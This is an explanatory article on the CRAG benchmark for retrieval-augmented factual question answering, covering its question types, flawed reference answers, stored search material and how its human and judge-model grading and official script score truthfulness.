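# The CRAG benchmark for retrieval-augmented factual question answering and what its truthfulness score measures

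## Retrieval-augmented question answering and the origin of CRAG

CRAG, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, tests how well AI systems answer factual questions when they can look things up. It contains 4,409 questions in English with stored answers, plus web pages and simulated database searches that a system may use. A team from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released it in June 2024. Its main score, which the team calls truthfulness, is an average in which correct answers count for a system, wrong answers count against it, and a reply such as "I don't know" counts as zero.

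Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a language model answer with the help of documents or data fetched for the question. Researchers developed it because of how language models answer without such help.

### Answering from memory

A language model produces text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. The facts the model can reproduce are spread across those numbers. No single entry holds a person's birth date, so nobody can simply look it up, correct it or see how old it is. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, calls this store parametric memory. It lacks events that happened after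 developers stopped collecting training text.

A language model often gives a fluent answer even when it lacks the fact, and the resulting plausible falsehood is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

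Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two causes. One lies in the statistics of training and would produce errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. They consider a classifier that has to separate valid statements from random errors, given an equal mix of both. Any language model can be used as this classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice its error rate as a classifier, minus two terms that are small in the cases of interest. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern points to the right one. On birthdays absent from the training text, the classifier does little better than guessing, so its error rate is near one half and the lower bound on the model's rate of generating errors is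 near one. They also show that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a model that has just finished this stage of training should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The other cause is grading. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. Tuning models to such tests therefore makes them guess.

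CRAG uses "hallucination" for any answer that graders mark incorrect, including one that repeats a mistake from a web page. This usage is broader than Kalai's examples.

### Answering from retrieved text

Lewis and colleagues added a second store of knowledge that people can inspect and replace. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system computes a vector for each question the same way, finds the few passages whose vectors match it best, and gives them and the question to a language model with 400 million parameters, which writes the answer. On Natural Questions, a widely used test, the system got 44.5% of answers exactly right, while the best result for a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval was 36.6%. Replacing the stored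 passages and their vectors updated what the system could answer without retraining the language model.

Current systems mostly work the same way, with a search engine or a database in place of the Wikipedia index. This requires storage and computation. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) proposes saving both by training retrieved knowledge back into a parametric memory.

A model that retrieves documents can still answer from memory. On Natural Questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A correct answer from a RAG system therefore does not prove that the answer came from the documents. Memory can also override the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of cases in which the prompt favours one answer but the model follows a different association because it was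 more frequent in the training text.

More often the problem is in the documents. A search engine may return pages that share words with the question but do not answer it, or pages whose answers are out of date. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* that most RAG systems of the time passed on whatever they retrieved, relevant or not, and that irrelevant text can make factual errors worse. They add a small model that scores each retrieved document for relevance. If at least one document scores high, the system keeps only the useful parts. If all score low, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the retrieved documents with web results.

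Yan and colleagues also used the name CRAG for Corrective RAG, their method for building a retrieval-augmented system, about five months before the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark appeared. The benchmark, which tests such systems, is unrelated to the method beyond the acronym and the general subject. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses "CRAG" for the method throughout its description. A paper that reports "CRAG" results on PopQA or PubHealth, two of the datasets on which Yan and colleagues tried their method, is almost certainly about the method. From here on, CRAG means the benchmark.

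### One question, three systems

The web summary of *KDD Cup CRAG Competition* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the contest, contains a question that combines these difficulties: "What is the opening stock price of landp last Friday?" The question dates from 28 February 2024, and LANDP is a ticker, the short code under which a share trades.

A language model alone was very probably trained on text that ended before that week, so its parameters don't contain the price and its best available reply is "I don't know". It may well give a number instead. *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (2023) reports a close parallel in which Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model of that year, was asked for the highest price of the share CC on 23 May 2022 with no price data to consult. It answered $149.99. Readers can't tell from the form of such an answer whether somebody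 looked it up.

A simple RAG system searches the web with the text of the question, finds a page on LANDP that gives a price from some earlier date, and copies that price. This answer is also wrong, but it comes from a real page, and a user who follows the link will find the number there. To avoid the error, the system has to pay attention to dates. CRAG stores when each web page was last modified, according to AIcrowd's *CRAG Dataset Documentation*, but a recently modified page can still show an old price.

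The third system first works out the date. 28 February 2024 was a Wednesday, so "last Friday" is 23 February. The system then recognises "landp" as a ticker and queries a price database. CRAG supplies one as part of its knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities (companies, films, people) and the relations between them. Systems query these through mock APIs, fixed search functions over stored data that stand in for a live service. *KERAG* (2025) reproduces a description of one function, which takes a ticker and returns daily opening, closing, high and low prices and the trading volume. The system has to pick out the opening price for 23 February. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024) describes another function, which returns prices minute by minute for the past five days. A system that calls it must find the first minute of trading on the right day. An error at any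 of these steps gives a wrong price even if the database is correct.

Dates also confuse people. In the contest forum thread *Are these evaluation qa values present in qa.json correct?*, saidinesh_pola objected that the stored answer for the "current" price of Teleflex shares was $249.07, although the closing price on 16 February was $251.07. The organisers replied that the correct answer is the one that held at the query time, CRAG's term for the recorded moment of the question. They added that a new version of the data had fixed some errors, so it is unclear from the exchange whether this price was right.

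### What older tests left out

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued in *CRAG* that existing tests could not show whether a system handles questions like this one, partly because of how the tests were graded. Older tests mostly compare a system's wording with a stored answer. Exact match requires the same words, while F1 and ROUGE measure how much the words overlap. These metrics work when a system copies a short span out of a document, but they work badly when a language model phrases the answer freely.

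Exact match and F1 can misjudge answers to CRAG's questions. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the stored answer to "where did the ceo of salesforce previously work?" is "marc benioff spent 13 years at oracle, before launching salesforce." The reply "Oracle" is correct, but it fails exact match and gets an F1 of only 0.18 because it contains one of the stored answer's ten words. A reply that repeats the stored answer but replaces "oracle" with "Microsoft" is false, yet it gets an F1 of 0.90.

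The older tests also tended to cover facts that do not change. Natural Questions takes its answers from Wikipedia. MS MARCO, a collection of 100,000 questions with passages from a search engine, includes questions whose answers change over time but does not treat them differently from the rest. For example, Lewis and colleagues noted that no system could match the stored answer to "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?" without the accompanying passage.

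Popularity also matters because facts about famous people and companies recur throughout the training text. A model can often answer questions about them from memory, so a test made up mostly of such questions is a poor measure of retrieval. Researchers divide entities into head, torso and tail, from most to least popular. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, correctly answered fewer than 35% of questions about torso and tail entities, even when the facts never change.

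The nearest predecessor was FreshQA, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, built from 600 questions. A quarter of them have answers that change within a year, and another quarter rest on a false premise, such as the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at an Australian Open he was not allowed to play. Vu and colleagues had people grade the answers, which removes the string-matching problem. GPT-4 without search never got above 15% on fast-changing or recent facts. (Yang and colleagues repeat this figure for "slow-changing or fast-changing" facts, which is not quite the same set.)

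CRAG's designers set out to fill two gaps in FreshQA. First, Vu and colleagues keep FreshQA's answers current by revising them, so they left out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week, such as share prices. CRAG instead fixes the query time and stores web pages and database records from about the same moment. Second, Vu and colleagues gave credit only for a definite correct answer, so a refusal received the same score as a fabricated answer, even though models differed widely in how often they refused. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT 16%.

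Yang and colleagues present the comparison in a table. The version here omits QALD-10, an older test, and merges two columns. RGB is a 2023 test of how language models use retrieved documents.

| Test | Web pages supplied | Database search by mock API | Changing answers | Torso and tail facts | Beyond Wikipedia | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | yes | no | not explicitly | not explicitly | no | 323,000 |
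| MS MARCO | yes | no | not explicitly | not explicitly | yes | 100,000 |
| RGB | yes | no | no | no | yes | 1,000 |
| FreshQA | no | no | yes | no | yes | 600 |
| CRAG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4,409 |

CRAG is the only test with a "yes" in every column of the table, which is unsurprising because its designers chose the columns. The table has no column for false premises, which FreshQA tested before CRAG did, or for grading, where CRAG differs most from Natural Questions and other tests from that period.

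### The makers and their aims

The paper has 27 authors, from Meta's Reality Labs and its research laboratory FAIR and from the Hong Kong university's two campuses. One of them, Wen-tau Yih, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on RAG. According to the datasheet in the *Supplemental Materials*, Meta funded the work, and students, linguists and engineers collected the data between February and April 2024. The paper appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

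By then Meta and the university had already used CRAG questions for the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual competition of the Association for Computing Machinery's data-mining group, with submissions from 1 April to 20 June. The contest page, AIcrowd's *Meta Comprehensive RAG Benchmark Challenge* (2024), lists a prize pool of $31,500 and a requirement to build on Meta's Llama models. Engineers were thus competing on CRAG from the start, which matters for interpreting later scores.

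Yang and colleagues set themselves five aims:

- **Realism:** the questions should resemble those people really ask, and a system that scores well should also do well in use. The designers consulted typical uses of smart assistants.
- **Richness:** the test should cover common and difficult cases. CRAG has five subject areas and eight types of question.
- **Insightfulness:** researchers should be able to see where a system fails, for instance on obscure entities or fast-changing facts.
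- **Reliability:** the stored answers should be accurate, and the measurements sound and easy to repeat.
- **Longevity:** the data should not expire quickly, and ideally the makers should refresh it.

The contest page's list has accessibility in place of insightfulness and longevity. Accessibility here means that everyone gets the same stored sources, so a better score cannot come from a better search engine.

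Richness can be checked in the data. The second half of realism is a prediction about how systems behave outside the test, which careful question writing cannot establish. Longevity is also hard to achieve in a test built on current facts. Storing the evidence keeps the "last Friday" question answerable permanently, but the question will always refer to a Friday in February 2024. Models trained on newer text may already have learned some answers that a system in 2024 could get only by retrieval. The organisers continued the series with a new contest, CRAG-MM, which AIcrowd announced in *Behind the Winning Strategy of Team db3* (2025), a look back at the first contest.

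## The questions, their reference answers and the search material

Each record in CRAG contains a question, its query time, a reference answer that graders compare responses against, and the web pages a search returned for the question. Some records also have alternative answers. Labels give the question's type, its subject area and how fast its answer changes.

### Eight types of question

Yang and colleagues sorted the questions into eight types by what a system has to do to answer them. In the table, the Yakult, gymnastics and Hamburg questions come from the Hugging Face copy of the data, and the other examples from the paper.

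| Type | What the answer takes | Example | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one fact about one entity | "where did yakult originate?" | 1,205 | 27% |
| Simple with condition | one fact, limited by a date or another condition | "what school won the women's gymnastics ncaa championship in 2022?" | 689 | 16% |
| Set | a list | "what are the continents in the southern hemisphere?" | 403 | 9% |
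| Comparison | the same fact about two entities | "who started performing earlier, Adele or Ed Sheeran?" | 536 | 12% |
| Aggregation | a count or total over several results | "how many Oscar awards did Meryl Streep win?" | 489 | 11% |
| Multi-hop | a chain of facts, each leading to the next | "who acted in Ang Lee's latest movie?" | 382 | 9% |
| Post-processing-heavy | calculation or reasoning after the search | "how many days did Thurgood Marshall serve as a Supreme Court justice?" | 180 | 4% |
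| False premise | noticing that the question rests on an error | "when did hamburg become the biggest city of germany?" | 525 | 12% |

For false-premise questions the reference answer is always the phrase "invalid question", which has its own grading rules.

Each question has one type label, although many questions need several operations. A question about the percentage of 2016 that an Adele album spent at number one on the Billboard 200 is labelled post-processing-heavy. To answer it, a system has to find the weeks at number one, count them (aggregation) and divide by the length of the year (date arithmetic). A question about Mike Epps's age when the film *Next Friday* came out is labelled multi-hop because it needs facts about two entities, Epps's birthday (18 November 1970) and the film's release date (12 January 2000). It also needs date arithmetic that accounts for the month, because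 subtracting the years alone gives 30 and the right answer is 29.

Other labels are harder to explain. A question about the number of professional teams in Los Angeles is labelled simple, while one about the number of teams in the NFL is labelled aggregation. The question about the cooling source of the Koeberg nuclear power station is labelled post-processing-heavy, although its answer is a single fact (the Atlantic Ocean). A question about a month's interest on a credit card balance states the balance and the rate, so it needs no search.

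The distinction between questions with false premises and other questions is just as loose. David Beckham never won the FIFA World Player of the Year award, so "none" would be a true answer to how many times he won it, but the reference answer is "invalid question". The reference answer to how many points the basketball player Michael Ruffin scored from free throws in a game in 2000 is 0. One finance question is about how much Voyager Therapeutics shares rose over the past month. They fell, and the reference answer is "-$3.26". Another is about the date of the first dividend on the stock SGML, and its reference answer is "none of the days".

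The boundaries between question types mattered to contestants because some prizes depended on them. The contest page, AIcrowd's *Meta Comprehensive RAG Benchmark* (2024), lists a $500 prize in each task for the best system on each of the seven types other than simple.

### Subject, rate of change and popularity

The questions cover finance, sports, music, films and an "open" domain for everything else. Yang and colleagues also labelled each question by dynamism, or how fast its answer changes. Real-time answers change within seconds, as share prices do during trading. Fast-changing answers change no more than once a day, slow-changing answers change no more than once a year, and static answers never change.

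| | Finance | Sports | Music | Movie | Open | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 434 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 437 (10%) |
| Fast-changing | 204 | 275 | 40 | 17 | 28 | 564 (13%) |
| Slow-changing | 183 | 215 | 152 | 253 | 204 | 1,007 (23%) |
| Static | 218 | 343 | 430 | 855 | 555 | 2,401 (54%) |
| All | 1,039 | 833 | 624 | 1,125 | 788 | 4,409 |

All but three of the real-time questions are about finance, so a system's result on them shows how well it answers questions about share prices and similar figures, not about live sports scores or breaking news.

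The type and dynamism labels are not fully consistent with each other. Yang and colleagues define a simple question as one about a fact that is unlikely to change. But finance has 466 simple questions and only 218 static questions of any type, so at least 248 of the simple ones are not labelled static. One of them, "what's auph's earnings per share?", is labelled real-time even though companies report earnings quarterly. Some labels seem to describe the kind of fact rather than the particular case. The number of times President James Monroe married is labelled "slow-changing", presumably because a person's number of marriages can change, although Monroe died in 1831. Likewise, Ruffin's free throws in 2000 are labelled "fast-changing".

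Yang and colleagues labelled popularity only for the questions they built from knowledge graphs. Of these, 661 concern head entities, 658 torso entities and 665 tail entities. They ranked entities by popularity, using rules of thumb that differ between types such as films and companies, and drew equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom. Meta's documentation of the published files lists no popularity field, so outside researchers cannot directly repeat a breakdown of results by popularity.

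### Questions from graphs and questions from web searches

Yang and colleagues built 1,984 of the questions from knowledge graphs, using more than 600 templates. Each template combined a type of entity with a relation, as in "what is the first album of [music artist]?" For this template, they filled the brackets with artists from the graph and took each answer from the artist's entry.

Multi-hop templates combine two relations that share an entity. In the paper's example, the first relation links a parent company to its subsidiary, and the second links the parent company to its chief executive:

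- (company 1, is parent of, company 2)
- (company 1, has CEO, person)

The template is "who is the CEO of the parent company of [company2]?" If [company2] is WhatsApp, company 1 is Meta and the answer is Mark Zuckerberg. The question names only WhatsApp, so a system has to follow the first relation backwards to Meta before it can use the second to find the CEO. A system that searches for the head of WhatsApp will find the person who runs WhatsApp, which is the wrong answer.

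The makers then paraphrased questions to vary the wording, which sometimes changed the meaning. The reference answer to "who made the creative decisions for hell swarm?" is the film's director, Tim Matheson. The original question was probably "who directed Hell Swarm?", and a producer or writer would be a fair answer to the new wording.

Answers taken from a graph are also only as complete as the graph. The reference answer for how many songs the singer Keith Sweat released from 1990 to 2000 is 8. He released several full albums in those years, so 8 is presumably the number of his songs from that period in the graph. A system that counted from a full discography would get a higher number, and graders would mark it wrong. The reference answer that 109 family films came out in 1994 may be too low for the same reason.

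Annotators wrote the other 2,425 questions, choosing ones that a web search could plausibly answer. They ran the search, read the results, and recorded the answer with the address of a page that contained it. If the results did not contain the answer, they searched further. These questions are more varied than the template questions and closer to what people type. They also lean towards facts that are easy to find on the web, because the annotators wrote them with web search in mind.

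### How query time fixes an answer

Query time is the date and time of the stored web search, in the Pacific time zone. It is not always when a person typed the question. Four finance questions in the Hugging Face copy have query times between 15:00:13 and 15:00:34 on Friday 23 February 2024, so a program evidently ran them as a batch. One is about the low and high prices of LECO shares on "the most recent trading day". The New York exchanges had closed two hours before the query time, so that day is 23 February and the answer is $246.46 and $250.

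The same question can have an answer at one query time and be invalid at another. For "did cádiz emerge victorious in yesterday's game?", asked on 27 March 2024, the reference answer was "invalid question", presumably because the Spanish football club had not played the day before.

A system needs the query time to answer time-related questions, but the contest did not provide it at first. In a contest forum thread titled *Is there any evaluation on data quality yet?*, xiwei_zhou pointed out that the evaluation program passed on only the question and the search results, which made time-related questions "a random guess". According to AIcrowd, the organisers added the query time on 24 April, three weeks after submissions opened.

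The recorded query time also sometimes changed between versions of the data. One question is about whether KIND or CASI shares had the lowest trading activity "this week". A contestant quoting an early version gave its query time as Wednesday 28 February 2024. In the Hugging Face copy, which comes from version 4, the same record is dated Friday 23 February, in the previous week. The reference answer is CASI in both.

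### How the makers checked the answers

Yang and colleagues describe two rounds of checking. In the first, expert annotators reviewed the templates, questions and labels. Two people looked at each item and agreed more than 90% of the time, and a more experienced auditor settled the disagreements.

The second round covered the answers. For web questions, two reviewers again searched for evidence that each answer was correct and complete, and a third person resolved conflicts. For graph questions, five engineers queried the mock APIs by hand and compared the results with the stored answers. This audit changed 5% of answers, or about 220 if the figure refers to the whole set.

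In both rounds, the auditors paid special attention to questions that simple baseline systems answered differently from the reference answer. This changed a further 2%. The method finds mistakes efficiently, but only when a system's answer differs from the reference. If the annotator and the baseline relied on the same outdated page, their answers matched and nothing prompted a second look. The engineers' check has a similar limit, because comparing an answer with the graph cannot reveal an error in the graph.

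### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Contestants soon found errors that the checks had missed or that the makers had not yet corrected. In the discussion *Data Quality Collection V2, Task-1*, xiwei_zhou objected to the reference answer "invalid question" for the date of Meta's October 2023 earnings call, because one of the supplied pages gave the date as 25 October. The organisers, most of whom worked for Meta, agreed that this was an error. In another discussion with the same title, jjplane reported problems among the first ten examples. The organisers agreed that the date of the last release by the group After 7 and the year in which One for All began performing both appeared to be wrong.

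Some reference answers were blank, including the one for a question asking who was vice president under Chester A. Arthur. Arthur had no vice president, so "invalid question" would have been a suitable answer.

The organisers rejected other complaints, not always convincingly, but they were right about a question on the Oscars. xiwei_zhou thought the best animated film of 2017 could be *Coco*, which came out that year, or *Zootopia*, which won at that year's ceremony. The organisers replied that the question specified the year in which the film "was honored", and xiwei_zhou accepted this. Three similar questions in the Hugging Face copy also use the year of the ceremony.

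Their defence of a tennis question is weaker. The question is which player won a Grand Slam championship in 2017, and the reference answer is Rafael Nadal, who won the US Open. A contestant replied with a list of that year's six singles champions, including Roger Federer and Serena Williams. The question and answer are still in version 4.

Several more problems are visible in the Hugging Face copy:

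- The reference answer for Brazil's total World Cup "victories" is 76 matches. Many people would understand the question as one about titles, of which Brazil has five.
- A request for three examples of stocks that rose that day has KNSL, TTD and COIN as its reference answer. Any three rising stocks would be correct.
- The reference answer for the number of games that the basketball player Anthony Davis missed in the 2021–22 regular season is 40. He played 40 of his team's 82 games, so he missed 42.
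- The reference answer for the earnings per share of LGSTW is "i don't know". In Meta's evaluation script, "I don't know" always counts as missing, so even a reply that matches the reference earns no point.

The organisers added alternative answers in version 3, so some of these records may have one that covers another reading. The Davis error would remain, because 40 is wrong on any reading.

Nobody can derive an error rate from these cases, because contestants reported the questions that looked wrong to them. xiwei_zhou did pick 20 music aggregation questions at random and reported problems with the first three, but two of the complaints were that the supplied pages did not support the answer, not that the answer was false. The third was that xiwei_zhou could find no record of a Grammy for the song "Plan B". The organisers replied to all three that web pages were not the only source and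 did not comment on the answers themselves.

According to AIcrowd, version 2 of the dataset, released on 14 April 2024, replaced low-quality questions and fixed some answers, and version 3, released on 10 May, corrected about 100 questions or answers. If all of the version 3 corrections were among the 2,706 questions open to contestants, they affected about 4% of that set, and the organisers may have missed other errors. Yang and colleagues give no dates for their audits, so these corrections may overlap with the 5% and 2% above.

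Results from different versions are not strictly comparable, because a system could get different scores for the same answers. The datasheet in the *Supplemental Materials* says that later releases will fix minor errors, but it lists no erratum and says that older versions will not continue to be supported.

### Stored pages and simulated databases

To collect web pages, Yang and colleagues entered each question into the Brave search service and stored up to 50 results. This produced about 220,000 pages, so almost every question has the full 50. Each record contains the page's title, address, date of last modification, a short extract chosen by the search engine, and the full HTML. A system has to remove menus, advertisements and scripts from the HTML before it can use the text, but Yang and colleagues estimate that full pages raise the chance of finding the answer by about 20% over the extracts.

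Some search results have nothing to do with the question. xiwei_zhou found that the pages for a question about the Indiana Pacers' points total in December 2022 were articles about superhero films with female leads. The organisers answered that real searches also return irrelevant results, which is generally true, but pages this unrelated to basketball look more like a mix-up in the data.

The simulated knowledge graphs contain 2.6 million entities. They include the facts behind the graph questions, randomly chosen entities of the same types, and decoys with similar names, such as "phantom" for "phantom of the opera". Irrelevant items outnumber relevant ones by more than 30 to 1, so a system that takes the first approximate match for a name will often get the wrong entity.

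Systems can reach the graphs only through 38 mock APIs: 19 for music, nine for finance, five for films, three for sports and two for the open domain. Most return one kind of fact for one name, and the system has to combine the results. For the Keith Sweat question, it could call one function to list all the artist's works and another to get each song's release date, then count the songs released from 1990 to 2000.

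The three sports functions return only football results, NBA basketball results and a play-by-play record of NBA games. For questions about tennis, baseball, ice hockey, Formula 1 or the NFL, a system has to rely on web pages, the general entity search or its own memory.

### How often the pages contain the answer

Yang and colleagues estimated recall, here the share of questions whose answer appears in the stored pages, at about 69% for the top five pages and 85% for all fifty. With fifty pages, recall is 93% for web questions and 74% for graph questions. Recall is lower for graph questions partly because a third of them concern obscure entities, about which search engines find less, and partly because annotators wrote the web questions with an answer on the web in mind.

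Nearly 1,400 questions have no answer in their top five web pages, and about 660 have none in any of the fifty. Roughly three-quarters of those 660 are graph questions, for which the mock APIs should help. The estimates cover only web pages, so they understate what a system that can also use the APIs can find.

A program first checked whether the page the annotator had recorded as the source was among the stored pages. If it was not, the makers gave Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct the question, the reference answer and the pages, and had it judge whether the pages were enough to answer the question.

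Yang and colleagues call this method heuristic, and the figures are rough. Annotators recorded source pages only for web questions, so the estimate for graph questions depends entirely on the model. The model was also given the reference answer. A short answer such as 8 may appear on a page in an unrelated context, and a careless judgment could count this as a success. For false-premise questions, it is unclear what counts as success, because no page will contain the words "invalid question". A page can at most contain the fact that shows the premise to be false.

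Yang and colleagues deliberately left recall incomplete to see whether systems admit that they do not know when the evidence is missing. They also report that this level of recall matches their experience of building such systems. On the forum, the organisers told contestants that the best reply is "I don't know" if the material does not contain the answer.

xiwei_zhou asked whether they expected the language model to know the answer in such cases. This is a reasonable question, because a model that remembers the right answer gets the point, while a model that follows the organisers' advice gets zero. The missing evidence therefore tests restraint only when the model does not know the answer either.

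### Three tasks and three sets of questions

Yang and colleagues defined three tasks that use the same questions with different material. In Task 1, a system gets five web pages per question and answers from them. Task 2 adds the mock APIs, so the system also has to choose the right functions, supply the right names and dates, and combine the results with the pages. Task 3 keeps the APIs and raises the number of pages to 50. The larger set contains answers to more questions, but the system has to find them among many more irrelevant pages.

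According to AIcrowd, the five pages in Tasks 1 and 2 are a random selection from the top ten. The 69% estimate is for the top five, and search engines usually put the best pages first, so recall in Tasks 1 and 2 is probably somewhat lower.

No CRAG task tests how a system gets its initial search results. The search was run in advance, with the exact question as the query. A working assistant could replace "last Friday" with a date before searching. It could also search twice, which matters for multi-hop questions. To find out where the chief executive of Salesforce used to work, a person might look up the name first and then search for Marc Benioff's career. In CRAG, a system can do that second search only within the pages returned for the original question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the omission and explain that it kept the contest feasible within three months. They suggest that researchers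 who want to test this step build a search engine over all 220,000 pages.

Yang and colleagues randomly divided the questions into a validation set (30%), a public test set (30%) and a private test set (40%). They published the first two sets, which contain 2,706 questions, with their answers. The private set, about 1,700 questions, was used to choose the contest winners. For later work, they recommend developing and tuning systems on the validation set and reporting results on the public test set, which has 1,335 questions.

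That number limits how precisely anyone can compare systems. Yang and colleagues put the margin of error for most categories below 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, based on the size of each category in the full set. For a share such as accuracy, a 5-point margin requires about 384 questions in the worst case. In the full set, every question type except post-processing-heavy reaches this number or comes within two questions of it. If the types are spread evenly across the three sets, none reaches it in the public test set, where even simple questions number only about 365. Post-processing-heavy questions there number about 54, which gives a margin of about 13 points.

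## How an answer is graded correct, missing or hallucinated

CRAG has two grading procedures. Human graders use four grades, and a program that includes a language model uses three. Yang and colleagues call the average score "truthfulness" in both cases, although the two procedures can give the same answers scores several points apart.

### Grading by people

Yang and colleagues give human graders the question, the time it was asked and the system's response, and tell them to check the facts with a search engine. The graders then choose one of four grades.

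| Grade | Points | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | correct, complete and free of false statements |
| Acceptable | 0.5 | useful and mostly right, but incomplete or with a minor error |
| Missing | 0 | no response, a statement that the system cannot answer, or a question back to the user |
| Incorrect | −1 | a major error such as a wrong date or number, or a response that is irrelevant, unintelligible, badly formatted or about the wrong place or period |

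Acceptable answers are hard to distinguish from incorrect ones, and this distinction affects the score most, by 1.5 points. Graders have to decide whether an error could mislead users about what they asked. An answer that names the right film but gives the wrong release year is probably acceptable if the question was about the title, and incorrect if it was about the year.

The printed instructions do not mention the reference answer, so a grader who searches the web can accept a response that contradicts a mistaken reference. For the question about how many games Anthony Davis missed, such a grader would presumably accept 42, although the reference answer is 40. Graders also had to check answers independently when Yang and colleagues tested five commercial assistants. The team sent the questions between May and July 2024, when many stored answers about prices and recent games were out of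 date, so the graders judged each response as of the date the assistant received the question.

Two people grade each response, and a more experienced third person settles disagreements. The first two agreed 94% of the time. At that rate, the third person would settle about 80 of each system's responses to the 1,335 public test questions. The agreement is unlikely to be luck, because two people assigning grades at random, in the proportions that Microsoft's Copilot Pro received, would agree only 44% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not report which grades the disagreements involved. The choice between perfect and acceptable changes a response's score by 0.5 points, and the choice between perfect and incorrect changes it by 2.

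### Grading by a judge model

For faster results, Yang and colleagues grade responses automatically in two steps. A response that matches the reference answer exactly counts as correct. Any other response goes to a judge, a language model that compares it with the reference. They used two judges, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (which they call ChatGPT) and Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, and averaged the results because earlier research had found that language models tend to favour their own output.

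Automatic grading merges perfect and acceptable answers into a single grade worth 1 point. Missing answers still score 0 and incorrect ones −1, so the truthfulness score equals accuracy minus hallucination rate.

Merging perfect and acceptable answers raises scores. If *p*, *a* and *h* are the shares of perfect, acceptable and incorrect answers, the human score is *p* + 0.5*a* − *h* and the automatic score is *p* + *a* − *h*. With identical labels, the automatic score is therefore higher by 0.5*a*. Copilot Pro had 62.6% perfect, 11.7% acceptable and 17.9% incorrect answers, so its human score is 50.6, and the merger would raise it to 56.4.

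The table applies the same calculation to all five assistants. Meta SG is Meta's assistant for smart glasses.

| System | Perfect (%) | Acceptable (%) | Incorrect (%) | Human score | Score after merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 50.6 | 56.4 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 49.3 | 54.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.1 |
| Meta SG | 52.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
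| Perplexity.ai | 55.8 | 8.8 | 25.3 | 34.9 | 39.3 |

Merging the perfect and acceptable grades keeps the systems in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG are practically tied under human grading, but ChatGPT Plus leads by almost 2 points after the merger because more of its answers are acceptable rather than perfect.

These figures assume that the judge accepts every answer that people call acceptable. If it rejects a share *x* of them but otherwise grades as people do, each rejected answer gets −1 instead of 0.5, and the automatic score exceeds the human one by *a*(0.5 − 2*x*). The two scores are equal when *x* is one quarter, and the automatic score is lower when *x* is larger.

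### What the official script does

Meta publishes a grading script in CRAG's code repository. The June 2025 version is written to process each response as follows:

1. It cuts the response to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. If the remaining text contains "I don't know", the response is missing.
3. If the text matches the reference answer, ignoring capital letters, it is correct.
4. If the text and the reference both contain "invalid", the response is correct. If only one of them does, it is incorrect.
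5. In all other cases, the judge model decides whether the response is correct.

The judge gets the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the query time or any web pages. The first rule in its prompt is that the reference answer is always correct. It therefore checks whether the response agrees with the reference, while human graders check whether the response is factually correct.

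Truncating responses at 75 tokens penalises systems that reason before they answer, because an answer in the third sentence of a long response may be cut off before the judge sees it.

The script subtracts the correct and missing responses from the total and counts the rest as hallucinations, without testing for hallucination separately. These include responses that it failed to grade. If the connection to the judge fails ten times in a row, or the judge's output has no readable score, the script counts the response as a hallucination unless another reference answer has already matched it.

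The script recognises only one phrase as a missing answer, "I don't know" typed with a straight apostrophe. In the notes that accompany the code, Yang and colleagues also count "I'm sorry I can't find ..." and similar sentences as missing if they contain no concrete answer. If a response says "I do not know", or "I don't know" with a curly apostrophe, the script sends it to the judge. The judge should reject it because it expresses uncertainty, and the script then counts it as a hallucination. In one of the worked examples in the judge's prompt, the response is that "it is not possible to determine" which of two companies has higher earnings per share. The example gives this response a score of 0, which leads to −1 point in this script.

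An earlier version of the script was even stricter. AIcrowd changed the contest's starter code so that the judge no longer decided whether an answer was missing, and a response counted as missing only if all of it was "I don't know". A judge prompt in the AIcrowd starter kit defines missing answers broadly and includes "I don't have enough information to answer". But accuracy is the only field in its required output, so the judge can't record an answer as missing.

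Contestants could adapt by making their systems use the exact phrase. The narrow test matters more for a commercial assistant that phrases its refusals in many ways, because the script can grade them as hallucinations.

The June 2025 script also cannot run as published:

- The main program passes five values to a grading function that accepts four.
- The function looks for "I don't know" in a variable that it has not yet created.
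- It then compares the response with each single character of the reference answer, because it treats a piece of text as a list of answers.
- The default judge is a version of GPT-4 whose name the function does not recognise.
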